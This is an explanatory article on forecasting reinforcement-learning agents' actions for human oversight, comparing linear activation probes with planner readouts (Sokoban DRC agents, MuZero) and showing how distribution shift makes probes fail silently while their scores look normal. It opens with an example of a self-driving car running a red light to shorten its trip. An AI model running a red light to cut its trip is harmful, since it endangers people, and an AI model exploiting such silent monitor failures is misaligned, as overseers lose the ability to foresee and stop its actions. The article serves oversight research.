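# Activation Probes and Explicit Plan Readouts Under Deployment Distribution Shift

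## Reading an agent's next moves from its activations or from its planner

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, for example to steer a robot or play a game. People who oversee agents want to know what an agent is about to do while they can still stop it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light to shorten the trip. With a forecast, people could intervene before the car reached the light.

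Most current agents contain a neural network, which computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. An overseer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the agent's next moves from these activations. Some agents also contain a planner, which tries out action sequences in a model of the world before the agent acts, and the overseer can read the sequence it has selected. Both methods can work well under the conditions in which engineers set them up, but they rely on different assumptions, so a change in conditions (a distribution shift) can make one unreliable and leave the other mostly reliable.

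### Probes

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and measured how well that layer's activations predicted the correct label. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without influencing it, although it has adjustable parameters of its own.

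For a yes-or-no property the formula is short:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer, $w$ holds one weight per activation, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum, which can be any number, into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The overseer picks a threshold $\tau$ and treats $s > \tau$ as a "yes". With three activations $(2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$, weights $(1.5, 0.5, -1.0)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82, which is a "yes" at a threshold of 0.5. Real probes do the same with hundreds or thousands of activations.

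The network computes its activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini language models. These probes classify the user's request, whereas a probe on an agent would predict what the agent will do next.

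To fit a probe of that second kind, engineers run the agent through many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish), save the activations at every step, and label each step with what happened afterwards. The labels arrive late. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who probe a puzzle-playing agent for its future moves, can assign them only after observing the whole episode. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which for a step with label $y$ (1 or 0) is

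$$-\left[\, y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s) \,\right]$$

This penalty grows steeply when the probe gives a confident score to the wrong side. The problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The weights usually stay fixed after training. A high score means "the agent will turn left" only because the two went together in the labelled episodes.

### World models, planners and plan readouts

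A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from an action. In the notation of Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, slightly simplified, it estimates

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1:t+H},\; r_{t:t+H-1} \mid \text{history}_t,\; a_{t:t+H-1})$$

That is the probability of the next $H$ states $z$ and rewards $r$, given everything up to step $t$ and a candidate sequence of actions $a$. The states may be camera images, object positions, or quantities that serve only to predict reward and value (the total reward still to come). A model that uses this last kind of state is called value-equivalent, and it can plan well even if no person would recognise its internal states as a scene.

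Wang and colleagues reserve the term for models that are at least partly learned. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also count hand-written models, such as the rules of chess. Their definition requires reversible access, meaning the agent can return to the same state in the model and try a different action, which it cannot do in the world.

A planner runs candidate action sequences through a world model, scores the predicted results and selects an action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version in which an agent first learns an approximate model of the environment's dynamics from data, then uses it to plan a sequence of actions.

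The plan readout reports the planner's own output, which consists of the chosen actions and the predicted states, rewards and values. It requires no fitting on labelled behaviour. The first action listed is the one the agent will take next, because the same output drives the motors, and this is true in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. Moerland and colleagues count such readouts among the benefits of models, since the agent can communicate both its goals and how it intends to reach them.

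For many planners, the guarantee covers only the next action, because they plan from scratch at every step. The game-playing agent MuZero does this, and Chung and colleagues point out that its next search may select different actions from the ones it had planned.

Many agents have no plan to read. A robot policy that maps camera images straight to motor commands has no predictive part, and Wang and colleagues exclude it from their definition. World action models are robot policies that generate future observations together with their actions, but a plausible prediction does not show that the model has captured what the robot's actions will cause. A language model's written reasoning is also not a plan readout in this sense, because the model's actions need not follow the text.

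### A shut door

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a workshop to an office. The door between the two rooms was open in every training episode, and a longer route runs through the yard. One morning someone shuts the door, and the robot has no arm to open it.

The robot's world model has learned from its training data that driving forward at the doorway leads into the office. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the route through the yard takes thirty. The planner selects the direct route, and the plan readout lists ten forward moves and a predicted final position inside the office. The robot stops against the closed door after six steps, so the readout correctly predicted what the robot would attempt but not where it would end up.

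Two measures keep these apart. Intent accuracy is how often a readout correctly states what the agent will try to do. Outcome accuracy is how often it correctly states what will happen in the world. "Intent" implies nothing about a mind here; it means the commands that the agent will issue. Chung and colleagues draw nearly the same line between predicting actions and predicting events. For the next $L$ steps, with $S$ for states and $A$ for actions, they estimate either

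$$\mathbb{P}(A_{t+1}, \dots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{P}\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{L} g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 \;\Big|\; S_t, A_t\Big)$$

where $g$ equals 1 when the event in question occurs, for instance when the robot stands in the office.

If the world model isn't updated after the collision, the planner will select "forward" again, and the plan readout will again correctly predict the attempt. Moerland and colleagues describe this as an agent that keeps relying on its old model after the world has changed, with performance that may deteriorate fast. But each plan includes a predicted position that the robot's own sensors contradict one step later, so comparing the two reveals the fault.

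Suppose an engineer had fitted a probe to predict whether the robot arrives in the office by the direct route. Let $I = 1$ if the robot attempts the doorway, $D = 1$ if the door is open, and $O = 1$ if the robot arrives that way. Then $O = I \times D$. In the fitting data $D$ was always 1, so $O$ and $I$ were identical. Fitting to arrivals therefore gives the same weights as fitting to attempts, and the resulting probe detects attempts rather than arrivals.

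In a hypothetical example, the robot attempts the doorway in 40 of 100 episodes, and the probe flags exactly those 40. If the door is open, all 40 flags are correct. If the door is shut but out of the camera's view when the overseer reads the probe, the activations and scores are the same, so the probe still flags 40 arrivals, but none occurs. This is a silent failure, meaning that the readout has become wrong while its scores still look normal. An overseer can discover the error by waiting ten steps and checking the office, but a forecast that has to be checked this way is a poor basis for intervening before the robot acts.

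If the camera does capture the shut door, the activations change, and the probe's score could go up or down because the data used to fit the probe included no shut doors.

Watching for unusual inputs will not reliably catch this sort of failure. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a shift detector on models that make predictions from tables of data. When the experimenters left the inputs alone and scrambled their labels, accuracy collapsed but the detector stayed at its no-shift baseline. The paper calls such a change "invisible in principle" to this kind of detector. When they instead changed the proportions of the classes, accuracy barely moved, but the detector fired wherever the new mixture visibly altered the inputs.

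### A bad network or a bad readout

If a readout forecasts that the robot "will drive at the door" and the robot gets stuck there, the readout is working well even though the robot is not. People easily confuse a failure of the robot with a failure of the readout, because both look like a system failing under new conditions.

For this reason, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, distinguishes how well the network performs its own task from how well the probe predicts some property from the network's activations. Engineers train the network and the probe in separate steps, and researchers have found cases where the two scores disagree. The robot's scores can also disagree in the other direction. If engineers retrain it to go through the yard whenever the door is shut, its deliveries recover, but a frozen probe may still flag arrivals through the doorway.

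The generalisation gap, the usual measure of how well an agent copes with new conditions, is therefore the wrong measure for judging a readout. It is the agent's average total reward in training conditions minus its average in test conditions, so it contains no information about the readout. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the gap can mislead even about the agent, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Judging a readout requires measuring intent and outcome accuracy before and after the conditions change.

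A probe can also find a property in the activations that the network never uses. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was irrelevant to the network's task, and Alain and Bengio found that even an untrained network with random weights cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A probe on the delivery robot might score well because it detects the robot's position in the workshop, which happened to correlate with heading for the door. Its accuracy on the fitting data would not show whether it was detecting the robot's position or its next move.

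### Four kinds of shift

Four kinds of change in conditions matter for these readouts. Two are changes in the environment itself, and two are gaps between the data behind a readout and the situations in which people use it. Several can occur at once.

**Changed appearance of inputs.** The world works as before but looks different to the sensors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Benchmarks imitate this by recolouring objects or moving the camera. A probe depends on the network producing roughly the same activations for a familiar situation when its appearance changes. If the network doesn't, the probe applies its weights $w$ to activations that no longer represent the same things. A planner depends on starting from the right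 state. If a robot misjudges its position in the dark, its predicted positions will be wrong from the first step, although the readout will still show the command it executes next.

**Changed dynamics.** The same action in the same state now has a different result, as with the door. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes this from a change that affects only the observation, not the underlying state. The planner is at risk because its world model may no longer predict correctly what follows from an action. A probe relies on the old relation between activations and labels, which has changed if the labels record outcomes. If they record attempts, the probe is less at risk, at least until the agent starts to behave differently in response.

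**Behaviour absent from the fitting data.** A robot given an arm may begin to push doors open. If the probe was fitted only to distinguish "drives through" from "goes elsewhere", it has no output for "neither" and will score the new behaviour on the same scale. The plan readout does not depend on past behaviour. A planner can select a sequence that the robot has never carried out, and the overseer will see it listed, though unfamiliar motor commands may be hard to interpret without the predicted states beside them.

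Those predicted states may be wrong here, because a learned world model has little data about actions the robot has never tried. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that a model's inaccuracies are especially problematic in optimisation. A planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted result, and an error in the model can make a bad sequence's predicted result look good.

**Longer inputs or horizons.** The simplest probe for a language model computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages these sums over the whole prompt. This works poorly when the tokens relevant to what the probe detects are a small share of the text. Fifty relevant tokens make up 1% of a 5,000-token prompt but less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token one, so the average moves closer to the value for the surrounding text as the prompt gets longer. Kramár and colleagues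 found that a linear probe of this type, not fitted on long prompts, missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones.

Planners' predictions can also get worse over longer horizons. A world model that predicts one step ahead can predict fifty by taking its own output as the next input, but Moerland and colleagues note that errors accumulate and the predicted path may diverge from the true one. If each step were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step prediction would be entirely correct about 90% of the time and a fifty-step prediction about 36%. Intent accuracy can also fall with distance, because an agent that replans at every step could change its plan at any of the fifty steps.

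## Linear probes that read plans from a Sokoban agent without a planner

An overseer needs a probe most when the agent has no planner to read. One such agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to look several moves ahead.

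### The DRC agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent to test whether a fairly ordinary neural network could learn to plan from rewards alone. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it carries numbers in memory from one move to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square that the network updates using the numbers at neighbouring squares. The usual version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It has neither a world model nor a planner, so there is no plan readout.

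Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent was planning by its behaviour. They expected a planning agent to handle new layouts, learn from little data, and do better with extra computation before its first move, and the DRC agent did all three. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 96% for the next best network. But many learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, in which case the agent would have no plan for a probe to read.

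Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and examined its memory. The board has 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets, and each layer of the network holds 32 numbers per square. The agent solves 97.3% of unseen levels.

### Two labels for every square

A probe needs a property to predict, so the experimenters had to guess what form a plan might take. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store it square by square, and chose two properties:

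- **Approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- **Push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Suppose the agent is about to push a box three squares to the right, onto a target. The box's square and the two after it get the push label "right", and the target gets "never". Drawing the labels as arrows shows the box's route.

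The labels come from what the agent later did, so they do not depend on anyone's view of good play. If the agent makes a push that ruins the puzzle, that push is still the correct label. The labels record completed moves, but the rules of Sokoban never change, so attempted and completed moves presumably matched almost every time. They also matched in the delivery robot's data while its door stayed open.

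For each square, the probe takes the 32 activations $g_{x,y}$ stored there and computes one score per class:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}, \qquad k \in \{\text{up, down, left, right, never}\}$$

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. It has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of five classes, and uses the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues call this a 1x1 probe. A 3x3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. The small size matters because 160 weights applied to a single square can't work out the route themselves, as a large probe might.

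The researchers fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 moves) and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw contents of the board.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the agent never visits most squares again. The 1x1 baseline answered "never" almost everywhere, and those answers were right 83% of the time for approaches and 93% for pushes. The paper therefore uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a class's predictions that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of its true cases that the probe finds):

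$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes, so "never" counts no more than "left". Averaging the paper's per-class scores gives 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85 for approach direction at the three layers, and 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 for push direction. The baselines reach 0.23 and 0.25.

With a 3x3 probe, the layer-2 score for pushes rises only from 0.93 to 0.95, while the baseline doubles to 0.52. Most of the information about a square is therefore stored at that square's own position in memory. The baseline is easy to beat because no linear function of one square's contents could find a route. Beating it shows that the network, rather than the probe, did the computation, but not that the agent uses the result.

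An overseer would care most about precision, or how often a predicted direction is right. At layer 2, it was 91 to 93% for push directions and 81 to 82% for approach directions. The predicted directions don't show when each move will happen, and probes for the action a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse.

The arrows can accurately show a plan that will fail. Bush and colleagues built levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward but blocks the corridor. In their examples with a corridor 14 squares long, the arrows showed this push in advance, and an agent playing normally made it and failed the level. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five steps first, the arrows extended backward from the far end until they reached the entrance,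 the arrow at the near box changed, and the agent solved the level. A reading taken early in an episode may therefore describe a plan that the network is still revising.

### Changing the activations to change the behaviour

Since a probe can detect a property that the network never uses, Bush and colleagues also tested whether the directions found by their probes affect what the agent does. They added a probe's weights for one class to the activations at a square:

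$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Adding $w_k$ to the activations raises the probe's score for class $k$ by $\|w_k\|^2$ whatever the network does with them, so a higher score is not evidence that the network uses that direction. The agent's behaviour changes only if later computations depend on it. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence than decoding accuracy, because a probe that had picked up a by-product of the plan could score well on held-out levels, but adding its weights would not steer the agent.

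The experimenters made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates, with the random-weight results in brackets.

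| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The success rates for the agent's path are weaker evidence than they seem. Random weights also worked about 30% of the time, with results that varied enormously between sets of weights, so merely disturbing the activations on the short path may sometimes be enough. The result for boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because random weights almost never produced it.

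Push direction is easiest to decode at layer 2, but the box interventions steered the agent best at layer 3. Without extra computation, the agent solved none of another 200 levels similar to the corridor ones, and some interventions enabled it to solve them. At layer 2, though, adding push directions did no better than adding random weights, so an overseer who chose a layer by F1 alone would have picked one where the decoded box plan had no special influence on the agent in those levels.

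Even a perfect intervention result would not show that the probe is reliable on unfamiliar levels. It would show that when the probe's direction for a push is active at a square, the agent tends to push a box there. An overseer needs the converse, that the direction will be active whenever the agent is going to push a box there. On an unfamiliar level, the network might compute a push in some other way, and the probe would output "never". The intervention levels were handmade but kept the normal rules and board size, so they hardly test this possibility.

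They also don't test a frozen probe on an agent that has changed. When Bush and colleagues followed the agent through training, they fitted new probes at each of 50 checkpoints, because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which was changing. Those scores show when the plans became decodable, but not how long an old probe would have kept working.

### Levels outside the training distribution

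The paper does include levels unlike anything in training. Bush and colleagues show five examples of each of four kinds:

- **More boxes.** With five or six boxes and targets instead of four, the arrows still connected boxes to targets.
- **A new wall.** When the experimenters blocked a route partway through an episode, the arrows moved to a different route over the next few steps.
- **A missing wall.** When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three examples and stayed on the old route in two.
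- **No agent.** The network received a board on which the agent itself did not appear. Arrows still formed and connected boxes to targets. In some of these levels they later vanished, which the paper leaves unexplained.

The levels without an agent are the most radical change, and Bush and colleagues take them as evidence that the network has learned a general search for routes between boxes and targets. That inference is reasonable, but the same examples are much weaker evidence that the probe remains accurate, because there is no behaviour to check it against. The label for a square is defined by what the agent does next, so without an agent the label is either undefined or, if the definition is applied literally, "never" for every square, since no box will ever move. On the literal reading, every arrow the probe produces is a false positive.

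So on these boards the probe detects a route along which a box could travel. On ordinary levels the agent usually pushes the box along that route, so it is impossible to tell from the fitting data whether the probe detects routes or upcoming pushes. An overseer who used the arrows to forecast pushes would not notice the forecasts failing, because the arrows look the same as they do on a normal board.

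The other three kinds of level allow a proper test, because the agent can act and its moves supply labels, but the evidence there is also a set of pictures. The experimenters designed the levels to make the plans easy to see, and they decoded some examples from layer 1, some from layer 2 and some from layer 3. They give no F1 score for any of the four kinds. Without one, the two missing-wall examples in which the arrows did not move are hard to interpret. If the agent kept to the longer route, the probe was right and the agent was slow to adapt, but if it took the shortcut, the probe failed. It would be simple, and far more informative, to run the original probe on a thousand levels with six boxes and score it against the agent's later moves.

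### The circuit behind the plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its routes by studying a different DRC agent with the same three-layer design. Each of its layers also stores 32 numbers per square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store routes and named them path channels. A high value in a "box down" channel at a square means that a box there will move down, so an overseer can read the plan from individual channels without fitting a probe.

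Some weights respond to the board and start a route by activating path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. Other weights then extend the route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, favouring straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a dead-end route and erase it. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

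Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's activations. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. In one level, they turned the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

They also compared path channels with probes by trying to force the agent to take a different next action. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, while editing along the probe's directions worked in 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. That conclusion is too strong for box movements, where channels scored 86.3% and the probe 82.5%, with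 overlapping margins of error. The probe's 20.7% for agent movement is also well below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved, but their experiments used a different network and steered it over a whole episode instead of a single move.

A probe's reliance on correlated channels matters most when conditions change, because the correlation may then disappear, as with the delivery robot's position in the workshop.

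### Whether the circuit justifies more trust

Held-out accuracy gives an error rate only for levels like the ones used in fitting. The circuit gives no error rate, but it supports specific predictions about new levels because the network applies the same weights at every square. A fifth box should start a route as the other four do, which agrees with the examples of extra boxes. Arrows should also appear on a board without an agent, since boxes and targets are enough to start a route.

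The circuit also explains why the network fails on large boards. Each extension of a route passes on a limited amount of activation, and the network was trained on small boards, where routes are short. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on larger boards, using a small action probe in place of its final layers, which only fit the original size. The network solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but no larger. On a 40 × 40 board, the stored route faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and the 40 × 40 level. The main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 board as 1.4, but an appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that setting.

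Earlier work had already found that the agent fails on large levels, so the circuit explained this failure after the fact. The repair is better evidence, because it followed from the explanation and could have failed. The explanation also implies that the arrows should stop partway along a long route, and an overseer can see such a gap without any labels. A probe showing this gap would be correct, because the network would hold no complete plan.

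This account of how the agent forms routes supports using a probe on new levels better than an F1 score from old levels does, but only for changes that the account covers. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They can't say when the agent will switch from one box to another, and they report that moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle sometimes changes which plan it selects for no apparent reason. Four other DRC networks that they trained separately developed similar channels and weights, so the circuit isn't specific to one training run, but all of these networks play Sokoban. An overseer who knows how routes form can tell which new levels are likely to break the readout, but still has to watch the agent play those levels to learn how often it follows the route shown.

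## What MuZero's search outputs mean and where its learned model fails

The DRC agent has no planner, so Bush and colleagues had to fit probes to find its plans. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, has a planner whose output an overseer can read directly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program with the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record average across 57 Atari video games. MuZero started without the rules of any of these games and had to learn its world model from play. That makes it a good test of the claim that a planner's outputs keep their meaning by construction. The claim holds for only some of its outputs.

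### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero consists of three learned functions:

- **Representation**, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, converts the observations so far into a list of numbers called a latent state.
- **Dynamics**, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a latent state and a candidate action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state.
- **Prediction**, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$, takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy prior, which is a probability for each possible action.

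Applying $g$ repeatedly gives a latent rollout, which predicts the reward from a whole action sequence. The rollout never produces a picture of the board or screen.

Before every move, MuZero uses these functions to build a search tree, with the current latent state at the root and hypothetical later states below it. It does this in many short passes called simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and follows, at every state it meets, the action with the highest

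$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the policy prior, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ is about 1.25. When the simulation reaches an untried action, $g$ and $f$ compute the new state and its reward, value and prior. The simulation then works back up the path, including the new estimate in each average $Q$ and adding 1 to each visit count.

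The second term is a bonus that favours actions with a high prior. Suppose two actions have priors of 0.95 and 0.05 and have been visited 20 and 5 times. Their bonuses are about 0.28 and 0.05, so the search will try the second action next only if its average value is at least 0.23 higher than the first's.

After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero draws its action at random with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root:

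$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours the most visited action. With visit counts of 30, 15 and 5, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$ and about 94%, 6% and 0.1% at $T = 0.25$. The agent takes the drawn action, receives a new observation and searches again.

All three functions learn together from recorded games. Training rolls the model forward along the actions the agent really took, for $K = 5$ steps, and minimises

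$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\right]$$

which penalises differences from the observed rewards $u$, the later returns $z$ and the search's own action probabilities $\pi$. No term requires a latent state to resemble the board.

### What each output guarantees

The agent draws **the next action** from the visit counts, however inaccurate its model is. If $g$ predicted nonsense, the counts would be nonsense too, but an overseer who read them before the draw would still know the exact probability of each move. After the draw, the overseer could read the chosen move itself.

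This guarantee covers very little time. In Atari, MuZero picks an action every four frames, about fifteen times a second. No person could intervene between the readout and the move, so a useful forecast has to include later actions.

An overseer can extract a plan from MuZero's search tree by following the most visited action at each level. In Go, every second move in this plan is the opponent's. MuZero may not take the later actions in the plan, because it searches again before every move, and experiments are needed to measure how often such plans match later behaviour. The later actions are also based on fewer simulations, because the visits at each level are divided among the branches below it.

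MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of its search tree, so some of the moves it plans deeper in the tree are impossible. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) shows part of a search tree for Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. One node placed a stone on an occupied point, and in others play continued after Black had won.

**Predicted rewards and values** have a definite meaning, because training ties $r^k$ to the points earned by the $k$-th action and $v^k$ to the return from then on. Their accuracy depends on the model, but they can be right even where the moves are impossible. Guei and colleagues found that values in Gomoku stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. $Q$ is an average over everything the search tried after an action, including poor continuations, so it isn't a forecast for the single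 plan shown to an overseer.

MuZero's latent states have no assigned meaning. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". To see what a latent state represents, engineers have to train a decoder on pairs of latent states and observations. This decoder is a probe with many outputs, and it has the same weaknesses as other probes.

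Guei and colleagues trained a decoder alongside MuZero for each of five games. On familiar positions, it reproduced the stones in Go accurately but left out the ball in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. On positions from the earliest training games, which were unfamiliar to the final network, it added blurry stones that weren't there and omitted bricks, ghosts and balls. A blurred picture alone doesn't show whether the latent state lacks the information or the decoder can't extract it.

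Training the decoder jointly also changes what MuZero stores. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided this by not letting the decoder's errors adjust the agent's network. In the video game Chaser, their decoder could locate the player's character from the current latent state, but no longer precisely from the state predicted five steps ahead. The plan readout and a decoder would therefore have been of little use to an overseer who wanted to know where the character was going.

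### Value equivalence as a goal and as a result

Leaving the latent states without a meaning is deliberate. MuZero's designers wanted a value-equivalent model, which only has to get rewards and values right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to a misspecified economic model that remains correct on the quantity of interest. Formally, take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model is value-equivalent to order $k$ if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$, the quantity

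$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\, \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k v(s_k) \right]$$

is the same in the model as in the world. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

A planner compares courses of action that the agent has never followed, so optimal planning is guaranteed only if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy. MuZero, however, trains only on data from policies it has followed.

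He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the learned model falls short. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout, in versions without randomness, so that each action sequence had one true result. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they computed

$$\left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k} \right|$$

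where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat{r}$ the model's prediction.

When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). These conditions favoured the model because it was trained on the same horizons and the same kind of behaviour.

The researchers then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. Models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

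An overseer should therefore trust a predicted value most when the agent is doing what it usually does. Predictions are least reliable for unusual actions, which are the most likely to need intervention, and when the model is used to estimate what would have followed from an action the agent rejected.

### Small errors over many steps

If errors are independent, a model that is right with probability $p$ at each step gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$.

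| Steps | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The two models differ little over a single step, but over fifty steps one is right more often than not and the other is almost never right.

Real errors aren't independent. A first mistake can put the rollout into a latent state unlike anything in training, where the next mistake is more likely. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this process and proposes further training on the trajectories that planning produces. But Guei and colleagues found that errors leveled off after about 100 steps in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, so $p^n$ is only an illustration.

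A model with better one-step accuracy can be worse for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three checkpoints of a world model on a task called TwoRoom. Their one-step errors were 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12 times the error of assuming that nothing moves. With near goals, planning succeeded in 78%, 84% and 94% of cases, so success rose as one-step error fell. With far goals and a 50-step limit, the rates were 54%, 12% and 20%, so the checkpoint with the worst one-step predictions did best.

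### Why a planner selects overrated plans

Errors compound in any long prediction, but a planner has an additional problem because it chooses which prediction to act on. Suppose ten plans are all worth exactly 0, and a model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner selects the plan with the highest score, so the plan readout overstates that plan's value by about 1.5 on average. The average overstatement rises to about 2.5 with 100 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000.

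Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, state it for planners that minimise a cost. Let $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$ be the predicted cost of plan $a$, with a prediction error $\epsilon$, and let $\hat{a}$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,c(\hat{a}) \;\le\; \min_a c_{\text{real}}(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,c_{\text{real}}(\hat{a})$$

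On average, the selected plan's predicted cost is no higher than the true cost of the best available plan, and its own true cost is no lower. The proof assumes that prediction errors average zero and do not depend on the true costs, and that the list of candidate plans is fixed in advance. Many planners keep adjusting their candidates towards lower predicted cost, which can lead them to plans that the model misjudges more.

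Jia and colleagues tested this with DINO-WM, a world model for robots, on simulated arm tasks such as opening a door. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final image is closest to it. The arm then executes the whole plan without replanning, so a readout of the commands would have been correct at every step.

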